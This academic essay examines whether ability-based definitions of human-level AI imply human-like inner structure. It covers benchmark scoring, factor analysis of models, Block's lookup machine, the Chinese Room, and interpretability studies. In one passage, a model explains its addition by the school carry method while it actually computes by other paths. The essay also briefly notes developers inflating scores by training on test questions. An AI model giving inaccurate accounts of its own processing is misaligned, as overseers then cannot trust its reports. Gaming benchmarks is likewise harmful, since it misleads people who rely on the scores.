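|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

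Fourati starts from 58 per cent for GPT-5, one point more than Hendrycks and colleagues now give. The fall to 24 comes mostly from the zero for memory storage. With an exact zero in any domain, every exponent from −1 to 0 produces a score of 0, so half of the range contributes nothing and the average can't exceed half of the arithmetic mean. (GPT-5 gets 16 rather than 0 at p = 0 only because the calculation replaces zeros with a tiny positive number.)

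The result is therefore very sensitive to scores near zero. If GPT-5 had scored 1 per cent for memory storage instead of 0, the same formula would give about 36 instead of 24, so giving credit for one recalled grocery list could raise the total by half.

The score also depends on the boundaries between domains. McGrew's overview counts long-term storage and retrieval as a single broad ability. Merging the two in GPT-5's results gives memory a score of 20, and with no zeros left among the nine domains, the coherence score rises to about 55. The arithmetic mean rises much less, from 58 to 62. Either way of dividing memory may be reasonable, but the choice doesn't change how capable GPT-5 is.

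Fourati points out that 24 per cent is closer than 58 to GPT-5's scores on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which were about 10 per cent in one configuration and 18 in another. This is weak support for the lower figure, because the percentage of puzzles solved isn't a percentage of human proficiency, and a test of visual reasoning can't confirm a measure of balance across ten domains. Other systems have since scored far higher than GPT-5 on the puzzles, but there are no matching domain scores for them, so we can't tell whether the agreement lasted.

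The strict rule can also be stricter than its purpose requires. When Fourati applies the geometric mean within domains as well, GPT-5's auditory score drops from about 60 per cent to near zero, even though it earned full marks for speech recognition. The score drops because GPT-5 failed the tests of rhythm, musical judgement and distinguishing speech sounds. Many educated adults have a poor sense of rhythm and are not considered deaf.

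Because no domain can score above 100, both methods give a total of 100 only to a system that scores 100 in every domain. Below that, they can differ on how far a system is from 100, which matters to anyone who uses the score to track progress. The case for the stricter method rests on the empirical claim that a serious weakness in one ability limits the others. Fourati supports this claim with evidence that working memory and processing speed constrain reasoning in people. Whether they constrain machines in the same way is a separate question, and the choice of domains also depends on whether findings about people apply to machines.

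### How psychologists arrived at the domains

The broad abilities of CHC theory come from factor analysis, a way of summarising many correlations. Suppose psychologists give several hundred people tests of vocabulary, general knowledge, arithmetic, spatial puzzles and memory, then calculate the correlation between each pair of tests. If people who do well on one test tend to do well on the others, a single invented quantity, called a factor, can account for a good part of the differences between people. Some tests will still correlate more strongly than that general factor predicts. Vocabulary and general knowledge might do so, and the psychologists can then add a narrower factor for those two tests.

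People's scores on different ability tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) summarises research in which the general factor, known as g, typically accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variation in scores.

A factor is a pattern in a table of scores, and several mechanisms could produce it. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) separates the statistical g from the idea of a single mental capacity that causes people to do well on every test. Some psychologists accept the statistical g but reject the single capacity. They argue that test scores could correlate because different tests draw on overlapping sets of processes, or because abilities strengthen each other as a child develops.

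The pattern was also found in humans, and Chalmers warned that correlations between human capacities need not hold in machines. GPT-5, for example, gets full marks in mathematics but can't remember anything from yesterday, a combination that would be rare in a person. The warning also applies to Chalmers's own capacity-based argument for superintelligence, which needs gains in one capacity to bring gains in others.

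### General factors in AI models

Researchers have looked for a general factor in AI by treating models as test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. Ilić and Gignac ran the largest of these studies, and its published version uses data from March 2024. They began with 3,862 large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. They then compared the models' scores on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge.

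| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variation on the first factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

All the correlations in Ilić and Gignac's study were positive, and they averaged 0.73, well above the human figure. An earlier study of 29 models found a lower average of 0.56, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). The earlier study split performance into comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, and comprehension explained the largest part.

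The narrower factors are more relevant to the ten domains, and they didn't match the human pattern. Ilić and Gignac chose their tests to represent four of the broad abilities in CHC theory and expected four matching factors below the general one. Their statistical model gave negative values for quantities that can't be negative, a sign that it didn't fit. After exploring alternatives, they settled on the general factor plus one that combined reading with specialised knowledge, with no separate factors for mathematics or reasoning.

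This is evidence, though not conclusive, against applying the human divisions to machines unchanged. The two researchers took existing AI benchmarks and used their own judgement to match them to human abilities. For example, they measured reading with history exams, which also require historical knowledge. None of the tests covered spatial ability, which may have made the general factor look stronger than it would on a wider range of tasks.

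A general factor may also mean something different in models than in people. Krakauer notes that developers build each model to improve on earlier ones, so early models do badly at everything and later ones do well at everything. Most models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and companies train them with known benchmarks in mind. Any of these could produce positive correlations between test scores without a shared capacity for reasoning. In Ilić and Gignac's data, a model's general score also had a correlation of 0.54 with its size, measured by the number of adjustable values.

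The factor may not be stable either. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that the first component explained 92 per cent of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024. It explained only 64 per cent among four models from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to train models to reason at length before answering. As Krakauer acknowledges, four models are far too few to establish a change. With so few, chance alone can make the first component large or small.

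A strong general factor is compatible with GPT-5's uneven profile because factor analysis compares differences between models. If every model scores zero for memory storage, that domain has no differences to correlate and can't affect the factor. The benchmarks in these studies mostly test text, knowledge, mathematics and programming, so they leave out most of the areas where Hendrycks and colleagues found the largest gaps. A single number may therefore rank similar models quite well without reflecting a weakness they all share.

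### Whether the score assumes a human structure

The scoring is still based on abilities. A system earns points for producing the right output, whether or not it has a separate part for each domain. CHC theory can therefore serve purely as a checklist of things that people can do, which is just as usable if machines divide up the work differently.

A checklist drawn from psychology has a practical advantage over one that an AI company writes for itself. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that a developer can't pass by choosing the areas where its system excels, because the theory fixed the domains in advance. The paper adds that later decisions about how to adapt the tests and weight the results don't have this independence. Somebody made those decisions specifically for AI, so readers need to know who made them and why.

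People make the structural assumption again when they interpret the scores. Hendrycks and colleagues say they test whether AI systems have the "underlying" narrow abilities that humans have. They describe low scores as deficits in "foundational cognitive machinery" and compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts. Those claims go beyond the output because they depend on the assumptions that a test which isolates a component of human thought also isolates a corresponding component in a machine, and that the machine's components depend on one another as they do in people.

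*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) explains what such claims would need. Describing a score requires only accurate testing and arithmetic. Treating the score as a measure of an underlying capacity requires evidence from AI systems that it relates to other tasks as the theory predicts, and using it to forecast performance elsewhere requires checking the forecast on new cases. A close association between a test and a factor can't replace this evidence, because it doesn't identify an internal mechanism. So a developer can report that GPT-5 got 40 per cent for working memory without a theory of how the model works internally. To say that its working memory limits its reasoning, the developer would have to improve its working memory and see whether its reasoning improved.

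### Leaked tests, misleading tests and outside tools

Developers sometimes train models on a test's questions or on very similar ones, which raises the score without a matching gain in ability. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording the questions or using different ones of the same kind. A model that has memorised the answers should then do worse. This check works less well if a company has trained its model on thousands of similar problems, because the model may cope with a new example of a familiar type and still fail on an unfamiliar type. Krakauer reports a related argument by the AI researcher François Chollet that enough training data can produce skill at a benchmark without any general capacity for reasoning.

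Other tests are misleading even when the test-taker hasn't seen the questions before. GPT-4 got no points for recognising letters, on items such as finding the missing letter in a word, but full marks for writing. A person wouldn't get this combination of scores, because people have to know the letters before they can write an essay. GPT-4 receives text in chunks called tokens, which often contain several letters, so it can write fluently and still struggle to tell which letters a word contains. The low score shows a real failure at the task, but it doesn't have the implications for reading and writing that it would for a child, and psychologists value a test largely for those implications.

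The same problem can make a machine look better than it is. A short quiz can indicate how much a person knows about a subject because the person had to learn the rest of the subject to answer it, but a model may have learned the quiz answers from its training text and have large gaps elsewhere. For comparisons between models from different developers, *When benchmark inferences do not compose* calls for separate evidence that the questions keep the same meaning for each family of models.

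Scoring is hardest when a system uses outside tools. Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "capability contortion" when a system uses one strength to make up for a missing ability. For example, a model with no lasting memory can reread a project's entire history each time if its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) is large enough, and a model that invents facts can search a database before it answers. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that these workarounds make a system look more general than it is.

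Their practical objections fit an ability-based definition well. Rereading everything takes a lot of computation, and it fails on work that accumulates over days or weeks. A search tool retrieves documents but doesn't by itself give the system a growing record of its own experience. An evaluator can test for both problems by setting longer tasks, limiting the budget and asking about private conversations that no database contains.

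But suppose a system with an external notebook passed all of those tests at a reasonable cost. Denying it the points because its memories were in the notebook would make the definition structural, by adding a condition about where a machine stores information. Dietrich and colleagues observe that people routinely think with paper and phones, which makes denying the points harder to justify. An evaluator can still report scores with and without the tools, since a buyer who plans to run the system offline needs to know how much of its memory it would lose.

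## Checking whether the definition says anything about inner structure

Most ability-based definitions don't specify a system's inner structure, so an evaluator who denies a system points because it keeps its memories in a notebook is adding a condition. Bostrom left open what a superintelligence is made of and whether it is conscious, and Chalmers stipulated that intelligence means behaviour and dispositions to behave. The earliest definitions of AI are similar. In *Will AI Succeed?*, Rapaport (2022) quotes the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer project, which gave the field its name. The organisers wanted to build a machine whose behaviour people would call intelligent if they saw it in a human. Marvin Minsky, who helped to write the proposal, later described AI as making machines do things "that would require intelligence if done by men". His description says that people would need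 intelligence to do the task, but leaves open whether the machine would.

A definition can leave inner structure unspecified and still restrict it, if only certain structures can produce the ability. Three claims about this are easy to confuse, and they need different evidence.

| Claim | What would decide it |
|---|---|
| The definition entails human-like structure | One conceivable counterexample refutes it, even if nobody could build it |
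| The ability makes human-like structure likely | Evidence about systems that people could build |
| The ability is compatible with human-like structure | One example establishes it |

The compatibility claim is true of human-level ability, because people have both the ability and the structure. The other two are harder.

### One ability, many mechanisms

Multiple realisability is the thesis that differently built systems can carry out the same function. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made it famous in the 1960s by arguing that pain is more plausibly a functional state, which we identify by its causes and effects. Some philosophers held instead that pain is a particular physical state of the brain. Putnam objected that mammals, reptiles and octopuses would then all have to be in that state whenever they were in pain, although their nervous systems are very different.

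Pain may still require some physical machinery. Block and Fodor distinguish two versions of the view that mental states are physical. In the stronger version, each type of mental state is a single type of physical state. In the weaker one, every case of pain is some physical event, but two cases can be physical events of different types. Putnam's octopus is a problem only for the stronger version.

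Sorting a list of numbers is a simpler case. Insertion sort takes the numbers one at a time and puts each into its place among those it has already sorted. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half by the same method, and merges the results. Both turn 4, 1, 3, 2 into 1, 2, 3, 4, and they agree on every other list, so nobody could tell from the answers which one was used. But their running times differ. For a thousand numbers in random order, insertion sort makes about 250,000 comparisons and merge sort fewer than 10,000.

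Putnam's theory, functionalism, requires more than matching answers. Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* describes its simplest version, which identifies mental states with the states of a Turing machine, an idealised computer. A machine table defines those states by listing what the machine does next for each combination of input and current state. The two sorting methods would have different tables, so a functionalist could treat the difference as relevant to the mind. An ability-based definition can't distinguish them unless it also sets a time limit, so it is "functional" in a weaker sense than Putnam's theory.

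### Block's machine

Putnam's octopus still has a nervous system, and both sorting methods actually sort. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) goes further and describes a machine that can hold a sensible conversation without doing anything that resembles thinking.

The conversation takes place by typewriter and lasts an hour. Because the keys and the time are limited, the number of possible conversations is finite. A large team of programmers lists them all, keeps those in which one party's replies are always sensible, and records these on tape. When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds every recorded conversation that begins with A, picks one at random, and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, the machine searches for conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. To keep the answers consistent, the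 programmers might write down what one particular person would say, and Block suggests his Aunt Bertha.

The machine never works out an answer. Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that all the intelligence it displays belongs to its programmers. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but they are no evidence that he is good at chess.

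The example also works for behavior other than conversation. Block argues that an intelligent creature could have senses with limited resolution, like a film camera that records only black and white dots. Such a creature could receive only a finite number of image sequences in a given time. Programmers could in principle list all of those too, and build a robot that acted as sensibly as a person in every situation.

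Block was arguing against the idea that the capacity to give sensible answers is enough for intelligence, by which he meant having thought or reason. Even if he is right about the machine, it still counts as human-level at conversation under an ability-based definition of human-level AI, because the definition concerns performance. But if something with a person's conversational ability could contain only a list and a search procedure, as his machine does, then that ability does not logically require human-like structure.

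*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, disputes his diagnosis and argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing, determines whether it is intelligent. Even if this is right, it gives no reason to add a condition on what is inside, because it supports judging systems by their behaviour.

Block doesn't require human-like structure either. He imagines Martians who trade with us and write for our journals, but whose psychology differs from ours as if a designer had made different engineering choices. For example, a human might draw inferences directly from English sentences, while a Martian first translates them into a logical language. Block thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call the Martians unintelligent. He rules out only certain kinds of processing, such as the table's.

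Block also points out that even a definition based on ability has to mention internal conditions to a small extent. Chalmers's stipulation refers to dispositions, meaning what a system would do in given circumstances. But a machine might believe that acting intelligently is against its interests, and a paralysed person can't act at all. Both have the capacity for intelligent behaviour but lack the disposition. Block explains that saying a system has a capacity means saying what it would do if certain internal conditions held, such as working outputs or a suitable motive. The system needs these conditions to show its ability, but they don't specify how it produces intelligent behaviour.

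### The size of the table

The entailment claim fails even if nobody could ever build the machine. Feasibility does matter to the claim about likelihood, where the arithmetic is decisive.

Suppose the keyboard has 50 symbols and the two parties type 15,000 characters in an hour, or about 50 words a minute. The number of possible strings is

50^15,000 ≈ 10^25,485

The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. The count of strings is generous, because most of them are gibberish. Block gives a lower count. The psychologist George Miller and colleagues estimated that there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and Block assumes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10^15 of them make sense. An hour's conversation of 100 such sentences could then go in 10^1,500 ways.

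He also describes a smaller version that stores the conversations as a tree. The programmers write only one reply to each thing the interrogator might say, so the tree branches only at the interrogator's 50 sentences.

| Method of counting | Number of strings |
|---|---|
| All strings of 15,000 characters | 10^25,485 |
| Block's estimate for 100 meaningful sentences | 10^1,500 |
| The same estimate, with one reply to each remark | 10^750 |
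| For comparison: atoms in the observable universe | 10^80 |

If each atom could hold one reply, the tree could store all 10^75 replies to the interrogator's fifth sentence, but not all the replies to the sixth. The tree would need even more replies than this estimate allows, because a real interrogator can also type nonsense, and the machine needs a sensible reply to that.

Block answers that his argument needs only a logically possible machine, which is correct for an argument about what the word "intelligence" means. He also tries to make the machine more realistic. The test could use Basic English, which has 850 words. People misread questions, get bored and ramble, so a machine that only had to do as well as most people might combine a smaller tree with conversational tricks. Or matter in some part of the universe might be infinitely divisible, so the tapes could fit into a space the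 size of a head. He concedes that the tricks only postpone the explosion in the number of strings. They are also less convincing for today's definitions, which require mathematics, programming and learning new skills as well as an hour of conversation.

Lookup tables work for small enough tasks. Chess programs use them for endings with seven or fewer pieces, and a program that follows such a table plays those endings better than any grandmaster. So a superhuman score on a narrow task is very little evidence of how a system works. The argument that the definition indirectly implies some kind of inner structure depends on how broad the tasks are.

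### Searle's Chinese Room

John Searle's Chinese Room, from 1980, is often cited alongside Block's machine, but it makes a different point. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a room with a rule book written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he uses the rules to work out which characters to write in reply. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running those rules as a program would do nothing more than he does, so Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

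Many critics replied that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle responded by imagining that the man memorises the rules and does all the work in his head, so that no part of the system is outside him. Searle says the man still wouldn't understand Chinese. His critics deny that this settles the matter, because the man might contain a system that understands Chinese even if he doesn't.

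We can apply an ability-based definition without settling this dispute. Searle assumes that the room's answers are as good as a person's, so by that definition the room has human-level ability in written Chinese. (In practice, a man using a rule book would be too slow to pass any test with a time limit.) If Searle is right, a machine could meet the definition without understanding anything. That matters to someone asking whether the machine has a mind, but not to someone asking only whether it can do a translator's job.

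Searle's argument applies equally to programs with human-like structure. He considered a program that simulates the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain, and thought it wouldn't understand Chinese either. In his view, a machine would need the brain's causal powers, which a simulation doesn't have.

Chalmers disagrees with him on this point. He has argued that a system that duplicates our inner computational structure, as well as our outputs, would also duplicate the important inner aspects of mentality. In one of his arguments, he imagines replacing a person's neurons one by one with chips that do the same job, so that the person's behaviour never changes. If conscious experience faded along the way, the person would still sincerely report vivid colours and pains while having hardly any. Chalmers finds it implausible that a working mind could be so completely disconnected from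 its own experience.

Block would disagree. He argues that a computer that imitates a philosopher by calculating the path of every particle in the philosopher's body is not doing philosophy, and he applies the same idea to a machine that simulates neurons. So the three philosophers disagree about whether a perfect brain emulation would have a mind, but an ability-based definition would classify it as human-level either way.

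In his reply, Chalmers also describes only what follows if a system duplicates human computational structure. He doesn't say that a system needs that structure to match human abilities. Responding to critics of his argument for superintelligence, he wrote that artificial evolution and machine learning could take "a route quite different from that of human intelligence".

### What limits on memory, time and data add

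An argument that human abilities make human-like structure likely can start from the size of Block's table, which no real machine has room to store. Time limits rule out other methods. For example, sorting a million numbers takes about 250 billion comparisons with insertion sort and about 20 million with merge sort, so a tight enough deadline would rule out insertion sort.

Shortage of data has a similar effect. Suppose a system learns from ten trillion words of text. Even if every word began a different 20-word sentence, the system would have seen only one in 10^17 of the grammatical sentences of that length, on the estimate that Block borrowed. Almost every long sentence a user types will be new to it, so to respond well it has to apply something it learned from other sentences.

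A buildable system with broad human abilities therefore has to produce its answers from something far smaller than a list of them. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon saw this as the purpose of intelligence, and Block quotes their remark that its task is to avert "the ever-present threat of the exponential explosion of search". He objects that adding this requirement to a definition of intelligence concedes his point, because it is a condition on inner processing. He also finds the requirement ambiguous, since some version of his machine might meet it if postponing the explosion is enough, while people might fail it if the explosion has to be avoided altogether.

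A definition can avoid both objections by limiting properties that an evaluator can check without opening the machine, such as its size, running cost and speed. Majumdar's measure of generality, for instance, includes a budget of computing, time and tools. The lookup table is physically impossible within such limits. The definition still doesn't specify how the machine works, and nobody has to decide whether the machine avoids the combinatorial explosion or only postpones it.

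Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a more specific result about what good performance requires. The proof turns prediction into a series of bets and measures how much of the best possible success rate an agent loses, which is its regret:

δ = 1 − V/V*

Regret here is 1 − V/V*, where V is the agent's chance of success and V* is the best achievable chance. Suppose an agent sees a red or a blue card, each equally often, followed by a blank screen, and then has to bet on whether a bell will ring. The bell rings 80 per cent of the time after a red card and 20 per cent of the time after a blue one. An agent that remembers the colour can win 80 per cent of its bets. One that has forgotten it can't bet differently after the two cards, so it wins half its bets whatever its strategy, and its regret is 1 − 0.5/0.8, or 0.375. If an agent's regret is lower than that, something inside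 it must depend on which card it saw.

In general, Nayebi shows that an agent with low average regret must have a memory that separates past events whenever they call for opposite, confident bets. This conclusion about inner structure follows from performance alone, but it covers only which distinctions the memory preserves. A number, a mark on a tape or a pattern of activity in a network could all preserve the colour of a card. Block's machine also meets the condition, because its position on the tree records the whole conversation so far. Meeting the condition therefore can't be evidence of human-like structure.

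Nayebi gets closer to showing that agents are alike inside by assuming minimality, meaning that neither agent's memory contains distinctions that the bets don't require. Two such agents that do almost perfectly on the same bets must divide up the past in the same way, though they may label the divisions differently. The assumption excludes Block's tree, which stores everything. The result also depends heavily on the tests. As Nayebi puts it, "Necessity is task-relative", and no theorem can show that an agent must keep track of something that no test covers.

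The same paper argues that agents need a lasting internal variable when the right bet depends on changing background conditions, and it compares such variables to emotions, which influence behaviour across many tasks. The comparison is suggestive, but a single stored label for the current conditions would be enough to satisfy the theorem.

### Whether hard tasks leave only one solution

A small memory and a deadline require some compact structure. To conclude that this structure is human-like, someone also has to show that few compact structures would work, and that the brain's is one of them.

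Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, argue that when a brain and an artificial network share a demanding goal, the goal tightly limits the mechanisms available to both. They call the general idea the contravariance principle. Harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two solutions to a harder task will probably be more alike. They picture every possible setting of a network's parameters as a point on a landscape, with better performance at higher points. If the landscape has a single peak and all good solutions lie close to it, any system that does the task well must have certain features. If it has many peaks far apart, the features of any one system are mostly an accident of its history.

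They have some evidence from vision, where networks that engineers trained only to name objects turned out to predict the activity of neurons in the visual cortex. They add that the task determines the shape of the landscape only after someone has fixed the type of architecture, and they advise modellers to choose tasks that matter to the animal and architectures that are plausible for a brain. Likeness to the brain is then partly a product of those choices, which a company that only wants a high score has no reason to make.

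Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turn the principle into theorems about layered neural networks. They distinguish two degrees of likeness. Two layers are weakly aligned if a linear formula, plus a constant, converts the activity of one into that of the other. They are strongly aligned if their individual units match one to one, apart from differences of scale. If two networks are weakly aligned at two successive layers, then under certain conditions

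share of matched units ≥ m/d

where d is the number of units in the first network's earlier layer and m is the smallest number of them that the task forces any such network to use. If a layer has 100 units and the task needs at least 80, at least 80 per cent of the units must have a counterpart in the other network. An easy task that needs only five guarantees a match for just 5 per cent.

A further theorem assumes weak alignment only at the networks' final layer. If the networks also contain no redundant units, strong alignment spreads back through the earlier layers, except for a vanishingly small set of parameter settings. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between artificial networks and brains is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks. This assumes that both the networks and brains are close to minimal and that learning doesn't steer networks towards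 the exceptional settings, and they acknowledge that both assumptions still need testing. They speculate that evolution may have made brains minimal to save energy.

These results make the likelihood claim more credible than it would seem from Block's machine. They apply best when a brain and a layered network learn the same task and it has one right answer, such as naming the object in a photograph. Two features of ability-based definitions limit how far the results extend.

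The definitions allow any architecture, but the theorems compare layered networks with one another. Yamins and Nayebi extend them to some other designs, including parts of the transformer, the architecture behind most chatbots. The theorems do not compare a network with a program that searches through millions of chess positions or proves theorems by manipulating symbols. Such a program can be compact and efficient and still be organised quite differently from a brain. Even a strict deadline for sorting a million numbers leaves a choice of algorithm, because several others are about as fast as merge sort and work in different ways.

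The other is that the definitions require performance at least as good as a person's, not the same outputs. The theorem about earlier layers assumes that the two networks agree, up to a linear formula, at the final layer. Two translators can be equally good and choose different words, and two programmers can solve the same problem with different code. A superhuman system must differ from people in at least some of its answers, or it would do no better than they do. The assumption that it and the brain are computing the same thing is least secure on the tasks where it most outperforms people.

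## Looking inside systems that match human performance

Researchers can test that assumption by examining how a trained system does a task that people also do. They have to specify what kind of similarity they are looking for, because a system can give the same correct answers as a person without making the same mistakes, or make the same mistakes for different reasons.

| Level | What has to match | How researchers test it |
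|---|---|---|
| Output | How many tasks each gets right | Compare scores |
| Errors | Which tasks each gets wrong, and how | Compare mistakes one by one |
| Representations | What each treats as similar on the inside | Compare patterns of activity, or predict one system from the other |
| Algorithm | The steps from question to answer | Change a step and see whether the answer changes as expected |
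| Physical organisation | The parts and their connections | Compare anatomy with the design of the machine |

Two systems can match at one level and differ at another. Insertion sort and merge sort, for example, match in outputs and errors but take different steps. People's algorithms are also harder to test than a model's, because researchers can change any number inside a model and see how its answer changes, but can intervene in a living brain only crudely. Most claims that a model shares a human algorithm therefore compare measurements of the model with a theory about people.

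### How one model adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, adds two-digit numbers. The model's artificial neurons are hard to interpret because each one usually has many unrelated functions, so the researchers trained a more readable replacement for part of the model, with 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many have a recognisable meaning, such as "a number ending in 6". The researchers could then draw a graph of which features contributed to the answer to a given question.

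For 36 + 59, the graph contains two paths that run in parallel:

1. On the approximate path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92.
2. On the last-digit path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5.
3. The two results combine. The only number within five of 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school, which is to add the units, carry the 1, and then add the tens. But when they traced the sum again within this conversation, they found the same two paths. Their explanation is that the model learned to explain by imitating the explanations in its training text, and learned to calculate by a different process.

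Because the graph describes the replacement and not Claude, the researchers checked these graphs by changing features in the original model. One check used citations to the journal *Polymer*, where adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year of publication. For volume 36, the same 6-and-9 feature was active. When they swapped it for a 9-and-9 feature, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit.

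This is good evidence that the model doesn't use the school method for this sum, but weaker evidence that it adds in a way no person does. The researchers point out that many people have also memorised the sums of single digits, and plenty of people estimate. The researchers didn't test any people. Their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes.

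Other models may add differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark found in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a kind of spiral. They propose that the models add by manipulating these spirals. The two accounts could be compatible, because a position on a spiral can record both a number's rough size and its last digit.

### Similar scores and different rules

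People and models can also solve a puzzle by different rules. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on ConceptARC, a set of 480 grid puzzles that resemble the ARC puzzles but are easier. Each puzzle is designed around a simple concept, such as inside and outside. OpenAI's o3 gave the right grid for 77.1 per cent of the puzzles, and people for 73.0 per cent. The researchers also asked for the rule behind each answer and judged whether it captured the intended idea.

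In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size and then by the number that stood for their colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer on the new grid. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached it with a rule about the second-smallest of the rarest colour numbers. Even the best models' rules captured the intended idea considerably less often than people's did.

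Some of this difference probably comes from how the researchers presented the puzzles. The models received grids of numbers, while people saw coloured pictures and so would not think of sorting colours by their code numbers. The comparison also favours people, because it included their rules only for puzzles they had solved. When the models received pictures, their rules often captured the right idea but their answers were poor. The best score was 29.2 per cent, by o3 with programming tools.

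### Comparing the mistakes

Wrong answers can reveal more than right ones because there are many ways to be wrong. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) compared the mistakes of people and two AI models on 400 puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. The human answers came from an existing collection with more than 1,700 participants.

For each puzzle, the researchers started with a short program that solves it correctly. For each wrong answer, they had a language model propose small edits to the program, and kept an edited version only if it produced exactly that wrong answer. Each version they kept is a candidate for the mistaken rule. In one puzzle, the solver should colour the odd shape red and the rest blue. A common mistake was to colour the rightmost shape red, which works for the first two examples but not the third.

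This method reproduced about half of the human errors and 51 to 63 per cent of the models' errors. Both groups tended to adopt rules simpler than the correct one, and often used rules that fit only some of the examples. The most common mistake in both was relying on the wrong property, as with the rightmost shape. It accounted for 45 per cent of the reproduced human errors and between 43 and 64 per cent of the models', although the human figure covers a wider set of puzzles.

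The researchers then trained classifiers to tell human errors from model errors based on the edited programs. A score of 0.5 means a classifier does no better than chance, and 1 means it separates the two perfectly.

| Test-taker | Puzzles solved | Classifier score against human errors |
|---|---|---|
| People | 59.9% | – |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 0.58–0.61 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72.3% | 0.57–0.63 |
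| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51.0% | 0.68–0.77 for medium and low effort |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.0% | (as above) |

For the two settings that beat people, the classifiers did not do reliably better than chance, so these models' mistakes were similar in kind to human ones. But the models made their mistakes on different puzzles than people did. Across the 400 puzzles, the correlation between human and model success rates was 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between model settings. Noise in the human data could explain part of that gap.

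LeGris and colleagues acknowledge that an edited program that reproduces a wrong answer doesn't show how anyone arrived at it. They often found two or more programs for the same answer. Their search also missed about half of the human errors, which may be the ones least like a machine's.

Multiple-choice tests give a simpler comparison. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) looked at questions with three wrong options. When the smallest model answered wrongly, it picked the students' most common wrong option 51.6 per cent of the time, and the largest did so 59.3 per cent of the time. Choosing at random among the wrong options would give 33 per cent. The models and the students may share a misconception, or one wrong option may look the most plausible to anyone who doesn't know the answer.

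### Predicting human answers from inside a model

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short questions about everyday events. In one, Ali turns around while either a painting or Chicago is to the north. Turning around doesn't change where north is, but both people and models did worse when the question used the painting than when it used Chicago. In another, coffee is on a table when Ali turns on the stove, and 79 per cent of people correctly answered that the coffee gets colder. When stew replaced coffee in the question, fewer than 1 per cent answered that the stew gets colder.

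People answered 71 per cent of the main set of questions correctly. Gemma-4-12b, the model that resembled them most, got 61 per cent, and its performance correlated with theirs at 0.89 across the 22 combinations of topic and question format. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored 90 and 87 per cent but resembled people less, because they avoided mistakes that people often made.

Studdiford and Lupyan then examined the models' attention heads, which move information from one word to another. To find out what a head responds to, they changed either the structure of a question, such as by replacing "north" with "south", or only its content, such as by replacing "painting" with "mountain". They then copied the head's activity on the changed question into the model while it processed the original question. They called a head content-sensitive if the content change affected the answer more than the structural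 change did.

The content-sensitive heads predicted people's accuracy on new questions better than the structure-sensitive ones did. Switching off the content-sensitive heads also made the model's answers much less like people's, while switching off the structure-sensitive heads did less damage than switching off heads at random. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people and models both rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning.

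The evidence for this is stronger for the models than for people, because the researchers could switch off heads only in the models. The content-sensitive heads also had only a small advantage after the researchers controlled for question type and the model's own answers. Some of the human "errors" may reflect reasonable assumptions about the question. For example, a reader who learns that Ali turned on the stove may assume that the stove has something to do with the stew.

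Another way to study representations is to see which problems a model treats as similar. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles, 100 for each of ConceptARC's 16 concepts. A human annotator with the list of concepts identified the intended one for 96.75 per cent of the puzzles. The models' internal activity was organised mainly by operation, such as moving or recolouring objects, and less by concepts such as inside and outside. The models therefore organise the puzzles differently from the puzzles' designers, but not necessarily from people in general, who might also group them by operation if nobody gave them a list of concepts.

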